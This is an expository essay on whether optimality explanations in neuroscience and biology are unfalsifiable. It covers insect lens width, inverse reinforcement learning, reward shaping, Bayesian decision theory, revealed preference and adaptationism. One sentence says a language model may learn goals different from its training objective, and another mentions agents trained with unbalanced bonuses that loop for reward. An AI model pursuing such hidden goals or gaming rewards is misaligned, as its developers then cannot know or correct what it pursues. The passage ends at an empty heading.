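# Are explanations of neural systems by optimized objective functions unfalsifiable?

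## What an explanation by an objective function claims

An objective function gives each possible behavior or setting of a system a score. When a lower score is better, researchers usually call the function a loss or a cost. Engineers use objective functions to design things. A delivery company, for example, may score its routes by length and look for the shortest. Neuroscientists, biologists and AI researchers also use objective functions to explain things that already exist. They argue that an eye, a nerve cell or a trained neural network is the way it is because this arrangement is the best, or nearly the best, for a stated objective among those the constraints allow. Constraints are limits on what is possible, such as energy, noise or anatomy. This kind of account is called an optimality explanation.

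*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez et al., 2020) sorts theories by whether they address what happens, how it happens, or why it happens. Optimality explanations are "why" theories, which neuroscientists call normative. They are appealing because one short statement may account for a great deal of detail. Critics in several sciences have worried that someone can find such a statement for any behavior, so that finding one shows nothing.

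### The width of an insect's lens

In 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow asked his readers to "imagine the problems concerned in designing an eye for an insect". His answer is still one of the cleanest optimality explanations in biology.

An insect's compound eye consists of many small units, each with its own lens and pointing in a slightly different direction. Each unit contributes roughly one dot to the picture. A fruit fly has about 800 units per eye and a worker honeybee about 5,500 (Land and Chittka, 2013, *Vision*). Barlow asked how wide each lens should be for the eye to resolve the finest possible detail.

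*Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) gives the derivation in its simplest form. It models the head as a sphere of radius R covered with lenses of width d. Neighboring lenses then point in directions that differ by about d/R radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The eye can't resolve detail finer than that angle, so the lenses should be as small as possible if geometry is the only limit. But light is a wave, and it spreads after it passes through a small opening. This spreading, called diffraction, blurs the image in each unit over an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of the light. The blur shrinks as the lenses get wider, so they should be as large as possible if only diffraction matters.

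Add the two angles to get a rough measure of the total blur:

blur ≈ d/R + λ/d

The blur is smallest where its slope with respect to d is zero, that is, where 1/R = λ/d². Solving for the width gives

d = √(λR)

The two angles are equal at this width. Adding the squares of the angles, another common way to combine two sources of blur, gives the same width.

For light with a wavelength of 0.5 µm (thousandths of a millimeter) and a head with a radius of 1 mm, the best lens is about 22 µm wide, and both angles are about 1.3 degrees. With lenses of 10 µm, the dots would lie only 0.6 degrees apart, but diffraction would smear each of them over almost 3 degrees. Lenses of 50 µm would reverse the two figures. Land and Chittka put the typical lens at around 25 µm and the finest detail it can resolve at just over one degree. They add that a compound eye as sharp as a human one would be 12 meters across,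 which follows from the formula because halving the smallest resolvable angle takes a head four times as large.

This formula has no free parameters, which are numbers set by fitting the data in question. The wavelength comes from optics, and the head radius is measured with a ruler. Barlow tested the formula on insects with heads of many sizes from the natural history museum at Cambridge University. Bialek recounts that lens width grew with the square root of head radius, as the formula predicts. A decade later, Richard Feynman presented the same argument in his introductory physics lectures and compared its prediction with a single species of bee. The two agreed to within about 10 percent.

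The insects in the drawers could have had lenses that did not fit Barlow's formula, which requires a head four times as large to have lenses twice as wide. If larger insects simply had more lenses of the same size, the lenses in the larger head would be no wider. If a large insect's eye were a magnified copy of a small one's, they would be four times as wide.

Something close to each alternative occurs within single species. *Bumblebee visual allometry results in locally improved resolution and globally improved sensitivity* (Taylor, Tichit and colleagues, 2019) notes from earlier work that in several ant species, larger workers mainly have more lenses. It also reports X-ray scans of six bumblebee workers whose bodies differed up to 2.8-fold in linear size. Lens width and the eye's radius of curvature grew at similar rates, so the average angle between neighboring lenses hardly changed. The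 larger bees had greater sensitivity to light across the whole eye but sharper vision in only part of it. Barlow compared different species, so these differences within a species do not refute him, but they show that eyes can grow by another rule.

The formula assumes that the eye optimizes sharpness, which is a sensible objective only when nothing else limits vision. This condition yields further predictions. In dim light, a wider lens helps because it catches more photons, and in fast, acrobatic flight the image smears, so finer resolution would be wasted. Bialek infers that large, slow insects flying in the noonday sun should reach the diffraction limit and that others should not, and he judges this "correct in outline". Horridge, in *The separation of visual axes in apposition compound eyes*, found that the eyes of animals active in bright light come closest to the limit, though none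 quite reaches it.

Later researchers have changed the objective itself. In *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, Heras and Laughlin score an eye by how much information it captures for a given amount of resources, counting those used by the light-sensing cells as well as by the lenses. Their model accounts for the unusual length of those cells in insects active by day, which Barlow's formula does not cover. It also needs more inputs, some of them uncertain. They could estimate how much energy a blowfly's light-sensing cells use only to within a factor of four, so they ran the model over a range of values.

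### From eyes to brains

Eyes suit this treatment because physicists understand light so well. *The design of compound eyes* points out that we don't know the constraints on livers and kidneys, or even ears and noses, as exactly. Brains are harder still, because nobody can infer the objective of a patch of cortex from its anatomy, and we can't use optics to work out what else a brain might have been.

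Many neuroscientists nevertheless think that objectives are the right place to start, and they take artificial neural networks as their model. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does its task well. Its builders specify an objective function, which scores the network's performance, a learning rule, which changes the connections to improve the score, and an architecture, which is the layout of units and connections. They do not specify what each unit will do. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) proposed that neuroscientists explain brains by the same three components. They argued that a catalog of what individual neurons respond to may never add up to a compact theory, but that an objective, a learning rule and an architecture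 might together account for those responses.

In their proposal, they acknowledged that a brain's objectives may not be directly observable, so investigators may have to infer them from behavior, neural activity or the way connections change. They also acknowledged that some rules of plasticity, the processes by which connections between neurons strengthen or weaken, follow no objective. For example, suppose a rule drives the strengths of two connections around in a circle, so that they repeatedly return to their starting values. No score that depends only on those two strengths can improve at every step, because after one full turn it must be back where it began.

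In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain optimizes cost functions, that these differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimization takes place within specialized structures laid down by evolution. They saw that the word "optimizes" could make their main hypothesis too easy to satisfy. "After all, many processes can be viewed as optimizations," they wrote, giving the laws of physics as an example. They therefore made the stronger claim that the brain has machinery that determines how each neuron should change to improve a global result, and further machinery that sets which cost functions its networks will face. If the brain lacked such machinery, they would be wrong, however well its behavior fitted some cost function.

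### Shaped by, optimal for, in pursuit of

The caution of Marblestone and colleagues applies to any objective function F. People who say that a system "optimizes F" may mean that optimizing F shaped the system, that the system's behavior is optimal for F, or that the system pursues F. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

To say that optimizing F shaped the system is to claim that some process in its history, such as natural selection, learning or an engineer's training program, changed it in ways that tended to improve F. Marblestone and colleagues describe the simplest such procedure for a network, called "twiddle". It nudges one connection, measures whether the cost has fallen, keeps the change if it has and reverses it if it has not, then goes on to the next connection. A network with this history was shaped by the cost function even if the procedure stopped early and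 left it performing badly.

We can test whether behavior is optimal for F by comparing its present performance with the best that the constraints allow. Bialek and his colleagues did this for a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's brain. They calculated the smallest movement that any device could detect, given the noise in the fly's light receptors and the blur of its lenses, and found that the neuron came within a factor of two of that limit for roughly the first 30 milliseconds of its response. But a high score does not show how the system achieved it, and it is weak evidence that anything tuned the system to do so when almost any arrangement would score well. The receptors in the human retina, for example, form an irregular mosaic, unlike the regular lattice of an insect's eye. Bialek and his collaborators calculated how much information an array of receptors captures, and found that over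 a wide range of conditions a random arrangement does only a few percent worse than the best regular one.

The claim that a system pursues F is about its internal workings. It means that the system steers toward a high F and tries another route if its usual one is blocked. A beginner at chess pursues victory despite playing far from optimally, whereas a bee's lenses pursue nothing, however close they are to the ideal width. Physicists can describe a thrown ball's path as the one that minimizes a quantity called the action, without supposing that the ball aims to do this or that selection trained it to. Selection for a result also need not produce a system that pursues it. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Similarly, a language model's goals, if it has any, may differ from its training objective, so its developers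 can know the objective they wrote without knowing what the model has learned to pursue.

### The criticism as an argument

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific theories from other theories. Barlow's formula is falsifiable because it rules out lenses that widen in direct proportion to the head. Levenstein and colleagues give falsifiability less weight. They treat theories as tools for solving problems, and count falsifiability as one merit alongside accuracy, simplicity and reproducibility.

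Testing a theory usually requires further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. To derive a width in micrometers from "the eye maximizes sharpness," Barlow also had to assume a round head, and his result applies only in good light and reasonably steady flight. When a prediction fails, an investigator can either blame one of these assumptions or change the objective.

Critics of optimality explanations think that this freedom is fatal. The best-known version of their complaint comes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 directed it at explanations of organisms by natural selection. In general form the argument runs as follows:

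1. For any behavior, there is some objective function that makes the behavior optimal.
2. Investigators choose the objective, or repair it, after they have seen the behavior.
3. What fits any behavior explains none.

Therefore, explanations by optimized objective functions are unfalsifiable, and they explain nothing.

The premises need different kinds of support. Whether a suitable objective always exists is a mathematical question, and the answer may depend on what counts as an objective. Whether investigators choose their objectives after seeing what they want to explain is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between fields and laboratories. The claim that a fit to every possible behavior is worthless as an explanation belongs to the philosophy of science.

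The charge of unfalsifiability depends largely on the claim that investigators choose the objective after seeing the data. Even if some objective can be found to fit any behavior, a particular objective may still fail. Maximizing sharpness in good light, for example, implies that lens width grows as the square root of eye size. The charge applies to Barlow only if he would have switched to another objective had the museum specimens shown a different curve. Someone who learns that a bumblebee's lenses widen in proportion to its eye can make such a switch by answering that bumblebees maximize sensitivity to light instead. The critic will then want to know which measurements, if any, that person could not have explained by changing the objective.

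## Why some objective can always be found

Suppose that every insect in Barlow's museum drawers had had lenses 40 µm wide, whatever the size of its head. Sharpness would have failed as an explanation, but a theorist could still have proposed another objective that scores each eye by how close its lens width is to 40 µm. Every insect would then be optimal. The same method works for any measurement, but it produces a trivial objective, one that simply gives the best score to whatever the investigator saw the system do.

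Behavior that unfolds over time is no harder to cover. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and π(s) stands for the action that the system takes in situation s. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the trivial objective as a reward:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π collects the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If the system does different things in what looks like the same situation, the theorist can include its history in the situation. So the critic's first premise, that every behavior is optimal under some objective, is true as long as any function counts as an objective.

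Nobody seriously proposes such objectives. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the trivial objective as an extreme case in which explanation becomes "vacuous", because the objective neither simplifies the data nor predicts anything beyond them. They judge an objective by how many phenomena it explains and how simple it is. The trivial objective for a policy does badly on both counts, because it must list the right action for every situation, which makes it as long as a full description of the behavior. The premise that some objective can always be found is more troubling if seriously proposed objectives are also interchangeable.

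### Different objectives with the same optimum

Bredenberg and Savin prove that if a network's connection strengths W* minimize a loss L, they also minimize infinitely many other losses. Applying any increasing function σ, such as the exponential, to L gives a new loss σ(L). Since σ preserves the order of numbers, W* minimizes σ(L) too, and there are infinitely many such functions. Watching the network learn doesn't show which of these losses it is minimizing, because any small change to the connections that lowers L also lowers σ(L).

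This proof is weaker than it sounds, because L and σ(L) rank every possible setting of the network in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for the warmth of days. Two investigators who disagree only about σ therefore have no substantive disagreement. If Barlow had minimized the square of the total blur, for example, he would have predicted the same lens.

It is different when two losses share a minimum but rank the other settings differently. Take a network with just two connections, of strengths u and v, and compare

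L₁ = (u − 3)² + (v − 5)²

L₂ = (u − 3)² + 100(v − 5)²

Both objectives are lowest at u = 3 and v = 5, so a network at that point fits both equally well. But their best settings differ if an experimenter limits the total strength of the two connections to 6. The best setting under L₁ becomes u = 2, v = 4, with both connections reduced by the same amount. Under L₂ it is roughly u = 1.02, v = 4.98, because L₂ rises much faster when v departs from 5 than when u departs from 3.

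Bredenberg and Savin give an example from neuroscience. Many neurons receive excitatory and inhibitory inputs that roughly balance. Some theorists have proposed that connection strengths change to preserve this balance, while others think the balance is a by-product of circuits that learn to predict their sensory input. Finding balance in a neuron doesn't favor either view. Bredenberg and Savin write that simple datasets may not be enough in such cases, and that researchers may need experiments designed to distinguish between the explanations.

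### Rewards that leave behavior unchanged

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from an agent's behavior, the reward that the behavior would maximize. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave some of the first methods for doing this and suggested using them to discover what a natural system is optimizing. The investigator usually knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads to each state. The agent maximizes its total reward over time, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

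Ng and Russell found that many rewards make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. They proposed choosing a reward that fits and under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all such selection rules as heuristics.

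Excluding the zero reward still leaves plenty of room. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how far one can alter a reward without altering the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to a new state s′. This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole journey the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so they can't favor one route over another.

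A rat starts in room A of three rooms in a row, A, B and C. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching C adds 10 and ends the trial. Going straight to C takes two moves and yields 8, while turning back to A once on the way takes four moves and yields 6. Suppose B is now given a potential of 5, the other rooms have a potential of zero, and γ is 1. The reward for entering B from A rises from −1 to 4, and the reward for leaving B in either direction falls by 5. The straight route yields 4 + 4 = 8, and the detour yields 4 − 6 + 4 + 4 = 6. Someone who saw only the new rewards would say that the rat likes being in B, yet its best route and all its totals are the same as before.

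Without the deduction for leaving B, the bonus of 5 for entering it would let the rat earn 3 on each round trip between A and B, and the rat would never go on to C. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures in training artificial agents to bonuses with no such deduction. They also proved that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes that preserve the best behavior in every environment, though a particular environment may allow others.

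Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. They considered an agent whose choices are noisy in a specified way: it takes better actions more often, but it takes every action sometimes. Suppose that this agent lives on a grid of 100 squares and has five actions on each, namely four moves and staying put. A reward for every combination of square and action consists of 500 numbers. The agent's behavior consists of five probabilities per square, but these must add up to 1, so it supplies only 400 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the values of the squares, that is, how good it is to be on each one given everything that may follow. An investigator can choose these values v(s) freely and then calculate a reward that fits:

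f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the squares that a may lead to)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a on square s, and λ measures how noisy the agent is. The terms in v have the form of a shaping reward. If v is zero everywhere, only λ log π(a|s) remains. This is the trivial objective adapted to a noisy agent, and it rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods in the field tacitly make a choice equivalent to setting v to zero, and so treat the agent as if it never looked beyond its next step.

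### Beliefs traded against costs

An agent that doesn't know the state of the world acts on its beliefs as well as its wants, and an investigator who has to infer both has another way to fit the data. Suppose that an observer must press a button if a faint light has appeared. Before each trial the observer gives the light a probability p, which is the observer's prior. Pressing when there was no light is a false alarm, failing to press when there was one is a miss, and correct responses cost nothing. After some sensory evidence x, pressing has an expected cost equal to the probability that there was no light times the cost of a false alarm. Not pressing has an expected cost equal to the probability that there was a light times the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, pressing is the cheaper option when

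P(x | light) / P(x | no light) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of false alarm)/(cost of miss)

The left side is the strength of the evidence. Suppose the observer presses only when the evidence favors a light by more than 4 to 1. The right side must then equal 4. A prior of 0.2 with equal costs gives 0.8/0.2 × 1 = 4. A prior of 0.5 with false alarms four times as costly as misses gives 1 × 4 = 4. Even an observer who expects a light on 80 percent of trials will behave this way if false alarms are 16 times as costly as misses. We can therefore explain the same behavior by a low expectation of lights or by a strong aversion to false alarms.

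Only some experiments can distinguish these descriptions. If the experimenter doubles the cost of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 8 under either description. But if the experimenter convinces the observer that a light will appear on half the trials, the predictions differ. An observer who had a prior of 0.2 and equal costs will now press whenever the evidence favors a light by more than 1 to 1, while one who already had a prior of 0.5 will still require 4 to 1.

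*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* deliberately uses this freedom to replace the costs in theories of control with prior beliefs about which states the agent will pass through. These beliefs are chosen to produce the same behavior as the costs. A dispute over Bayesian models of the brain also centers on this freedom.

### Wald's theorem

Theorists often cite the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to argue that a behavior is optimal under some prior. The theorem is strong, but it covers less than they sometimes suppose.

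Suppose that the observer of the faint light relies on an instrument that gives the right reading 80 percent of the time, whether or not there was a light. All errors are equally bad. Four simple rules are available:

| Rule | Errors when there is a light | Errors when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reading | 20% | 20% |
| Always press | 0% | 100% |
| Never press | 100% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the reading | 80% | 80% |

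A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. "Do the opposite" is inadmissible, because following the reading is better in both columns. The other three are admissible. A Bayes rule has the lowest expected loss under some prior. Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for every rule some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state.

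If the world has finitely many possible states, every admissible rule is optimal under some prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the geometry behind this. Each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its error rate when there is a light and its error rate when there is none. An observer may also choose between rules at random, which makes the points between them available too, so the set of points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this set. Because the set is convex, a straight line can be drawn through that rule's point with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states under which no other rule has a lower average error, and those weights are the prior.

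With infinitely many states, the conclusion requires further conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, proved that it holds if the set of states is compact (for a range of numbers, this means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints) and the expected loss of every rule varies continuously with the state. They also showed that the conclusion can fail if either condition is dropped. The conditions are not met when the task is to estimate the center of a bell curve that could lie anywhere on the number line. Most people would take the average of their measurements. This rule is admissible when the loss is the squared error, but no prior makes it optimal. It is only the limit of the rules that are optimal for wider and wider priors.

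The theorem also takes the loss as given, and this matters more for the critic's premise. Under every prior, "do the opposite" has an error rate of 80 percent and "follow the reading" has an error rate of 20 percent, so no belief about how often lights appear can make "do the opposite" optimal. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* overlooks this restriction when it takes the theorem to suggest that any behavior, including pathological behavior, is optimal under some prior belief. *Observing the Observer (I)* lets the theorist choose the loss as well as the prior. A suitable pair then always exists, but only because the theorist may pick a loss that punishes correct answers or punishes nothing. The theorist could also suppose that the observer believes the instrument's wires are crossed. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* is more careful and applies the theorem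 only to admissible rules.

Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee a unique prior. With equal costs, following the reading is optimal for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* distinguishes admissible estimators from which the prior can be recovered from those that are optimal under uncountably many priors.

### Goals and irrationality

All these results assume that the system chooses well or errs in some known way. People make systematic mistakes, and an investigator who allows for mistakes has to infer them along with the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusions.

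Any reward is then compatible with any policy, since some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Someone who eats chocolate every day may like it and choose what she likes, detest it and reliably choose what she detests, or want nothing and act from fixed habits. The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which seems to favor the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't identify the right account, at least if it means the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for someone who likes chocolate and plans well into a program for someone who detests it and plans perversely. The two programs are almost the same length. Any planner and reward together determine the policy, so a program that specifies them can't be much shorter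 than the shortest program for the policy itself. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a trivial account, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always returns that policy. Trivial accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be.

The proof requires a programming language in which such small changes take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but do not prove, that the account we would find reasonable is longer than the trivial ones. They note that a reasonable account must specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as rational that we can't get from observation.

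More observations of behavior don't solve this problem, since the perverse planner with the reversed reward does the same thing as the ordinary planner in every environment. The ambiguity therefore doesn't affect predictions of behavior, but it matters to someone who wants to help the chocolate eater get what she wants. It matters less for an optimality explanation, which includes the claim that the system does what is best for its objective and so specifies the planner. The problem returns when that claim fails a test and its defenders start to adjust the planner. The proof also covers only behavior, and leaves open whether evidence from inside a person's head could be used to determine what she likes or loathes.

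### Choices that no utility explains

Economists faced the critic's premise long before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. They explain what people buy by assuming that buyers maximize utility, a score for each bundle of goods, within their budgets. If utility can be anything, this assumption rules out no purchase, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them. So economists usually also assume that more of a good is always better, that utility depends only on the goods, and that it stays the same from one purchase to the next. Under these restrictions, two purchases can be enough to refute the theory.

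Suppose a buyer chooses amounts of apples and bread. On Monday, apples cost 1 and bread costs 2, and the buyer takes one unit of apples and two of bread, written (1, 2), for a total of 5. The bundle (2, 1) would have cost 4, leaving 1 to spend on more food, so (1, 2) must have the higher utility. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes (2, 1) for 5 when (1, 2) would have cost 4. By the same reasoning, (2, 1) must have the higher utility. No utility function can fit both choices, because each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

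The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. Take any finite list of purchases, where the buyer faces prices pᵢ and takes bundle xᵢ on occasion i, and write pᵢ·xⱼ for what bundle xⱼ would have cost on that occasion. Some utility function that increases with every good accounts for all the purchases if and only if there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of occasions i and j,

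Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

The Uᵢ serve as the utilities of the bundles the buyer chose. In the example, the bracket equals 4 − 5 = −1 both times, so the condition requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λ's are positive. With more purchases, the contradiction may involve a longer cycle, in which the buyer reveals a preference for one bundle over a second, for the second over a third, and so on back to the first. A plasticity rule that drives two connections around in a circle follows no objective for much the same reason.

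Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Many different utility functions fit any finite list of purchases that contains no contradiction, and some lists could not have contained one. If prices stay fixed and only the buyer's income changes, a buyer who spends the whole budget each time can't contradict an earlier choice, because the larger bundle was unaffordable whenever the buyer chose the smaller one. For a contradiction to be possible, prices have to vary so that each bundle is sometimes affordable when the buyer chooses the other. Similarly, the utilities that researchers now fit to language models' choices have empirical content only if those choices could have been inconsistent.

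A defender could still claim that the Monday and Tuesday shopper is optimizing an objective, by saying that the shopper's tastes changed overnight or that the shopper enjoys buying whatever is expensive. Either reply gives up one of the restrictions, and giving up enough of them makes the trivial objective available again.

### Watching one agent in several environments

In inverse reinforcement learning, experimenters can learn more about an agent's rewards by changing its environment, much as economists can learn more about a consumer's preferences by changing prices. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, less rewarding than x but on some of the shortest paths. Its behavior in the original maze doesn't distinguish between these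 possibilities. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's route shows that it values y, and a further arrangement shows that it prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

They then asked how many environments an experimenter would need if the experimenter could build any environment. In their procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of squares, many pairs at a time, and the experimenter keeps the winners until only the best square is left. The experimenter finds the worst square in the same way. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. The odds at which the agent switches measure how good the square is on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can find these odds for all the squares at once by repeatedly halving the range of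 possible odds. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the precision required. For 100 squares and a precision of 1 percent, about 20 environments are enough.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such power over a real animal's surroundings, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward is 10. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

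Testing the agent in more mazes can't remove all the ambiguity about its rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change what the agent does, but this only changes the scale on which reward is measured. A reward of zero everywhere can't be ruled out either, because an agent that cares about nothing may happen to walk exactly as if it cared about x and y, so the experimenter has to assume that the animal wants something.

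For the noisy agents that Cao and colleagues study, two environments are enough if the agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. On the grid of 100 squares, the behavior in one environment is compatible with any values for the squares. But if the agent has the same reward in both environments, the rewards calculated from the two sets of values must agree for all 500 combinations of square and action, which gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns. If the equations have a solution, it determines the reward up to an added constant. For almost any two behaviors picked at random, the equations have no solution. So behavior can refute the hypothesis that an agent maximizes the same reward in both environments, but not the hypothesis that it maximizes some reward in one of them.

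Both results depend on assumptions about the form of the reward. Amin and Singh attach rewards to squares, and Cao and colleagues to combinations of square and action. If rewards may depend on where each move ends, shaping is possible again, and no change of environment will expose it. Cao and colleagues also assume that the investigator knows the agent's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a test without this assumption, in a small domain with two experts. For every combination of discount factors, some reward fitted the experts' behavior, but about 40 percent of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks.

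### Some objective and this objective

The critic's first premise is that for any behavior of a system, some objective makes that behavior optimal. This doesn't imply that a single objective makes every possible behavior optimal. Only an objective that gives every behavior the same score does that, so it is the only unfalsifiable one. Even the trivial objective that favors lenses 40 µm wide can be falsified, because the next insect may have lenses 30 µm wide.

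Between a constant score and a fully specified objective such as Barlow's lie objectives with some free parameters. Suppose that a theorist is unsure how much diffraction matters to an insect compared with the spacing of its lenses, and gives it an adjustable weight c:

blur ≈ d/R + cλ/d

The best lens width is now √(cλR), where λ is again the wavelength of light, R is the head radius, and c is a constant the theorist chooses. A single insect can't refute this theory. If its head has a radius of 1 mm and its lenses are 45 µm wide, about twice what Barlow would predict, the theorist sets c to 4. But with c fixed at 4 for all insects, a head four times as large must have lenses 90 µm wide. If all insects had lenses 40 µm wide, whatever their head size, the theory would be refuted for every value of c.

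A theorist who also lets c differ from one insect to the next can fit that world and every other world, because there is then one free parameter for each measurement and no measurement is left to test the theory.

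## The charge of storytelling in evolutionary biology

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized adaptationism, the view that natural selection for some function best explains most traits of organisms. They accused many evolutionary biologists of adjusting their explanations to fit each new case. "Panglossian" refers to Dr. Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that we have noses in order to wear spectacles. Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would have objected less strongly if evidence in a particular case could have led biologists to reject an adaptive explanation.

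### Traits, trade-offs and replacement stories

Gould and Lewontin began by criticizing how biologists divide an organism into traits and look for the function of each. They argued that the human chin is the product of two growth fields in the jaw, so selection may never have shaped it separately. An optimality explanation that varies one feature while holding the rest of the animal fixed similarly assumes that selection could shape that feature separately.

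When a part is worse than it could be, adaptationists usually reply that the organism must compromise between competing demands. Gould and Lewontin accepted that such trade-offs exist, but objected that this reply turns every imperfection into a sign of optimal design at a higher level. They had reason to worry if theorists are allowed to choose how to weight the demands after seeing the animal, because many compromises are optimal under some weighting.

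Gould and Lewontin summed up another habit as "If one adaptive argument fails, try another." Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles. Anthropologists first explained the facial shape of Arctic peoples as protection against cold, and then as an adaptation to heavy chewing. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanations might all be right, but they objected that a failure always prompted a search for another function. If nobody could think of one, biologists could plead ignorance of the animal's life. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, did this in 1899. He suggested that land snails might be greatly affected by differences in their surroundings that are too slight for us to recognize.

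Their most detailed case concerned mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away. He did this once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates. Both kinds of aggression then declined, and attacks on mates almost stopped. Barash reasoned that a male gains from driving off rivals, and from replacing an unfaithful mate, only while another male could still father the young.

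Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have checked by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and never saw a male attack his mate after meeting the dummy. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. They also presumed that any careful study would give results consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin objected to this presumption, asking what good is "a theory that cannot fail in careful study."

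However, the suggestion about scarce mates could have been tested by counting the unmated females in both species. Barash's explanation was also testable, and Gould and Lewontin themselves proposed an experiment. The bluebird case is good evidence that some investigators protected their explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations were impossible to refute. Gould and Lewontin also tell a story in which a simple observation refuted an explanation of this kind. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges of our fingertips must protect the openings of the sweat glands, which he thought lay between the ridges. Galton replied that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

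### By-products, drift and limits on development

Gould and Lewontin considered the adaptationists' neglect of other explanations as serious a fault as their readiness to replace one adaptive story with another. A trait may have spread by genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs in any finite population. Even a helpful new mutation usually disappears by chance. One that gives its bearers a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of becoming established. In small populations, drift can also spread a slightly harmful variant to every member.

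A trait may also be a by-product of selection for something else. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, brain size typically scales with body size to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. Several biologists, including Gould himself, had looked for the advantage of this relationship. But breeding experiments with mice indicated that selection for body size alone produces a power of about 0.35, so no separate advantage in brain size is needed to explain the relationship.

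Development and ancestry limit the variation available to selection. Early stages of an embryo are hard to change without disrupting everything that follows, and no insect is as large as an elephant. Which of several equally good designs evolves can also depend on history. The land snail *Cerion* has evolved thick, white, squat shells on many windy Bahamian coasts, and Gould and Lewontin counted 12 combinations of developmental routes to these shells. They doubted that much would be learned by asking why different routes were optimal on different islands.

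These alternatives give an investigator something to conclude when an optimality explanation fails, and some of them make predictions of their own. But a theorist can also turn them into constraints in a revised optimality model. With enough constraints, the observed animal can become the only one possible in the model, which makes it trivially the best.

### Was the problem hard?

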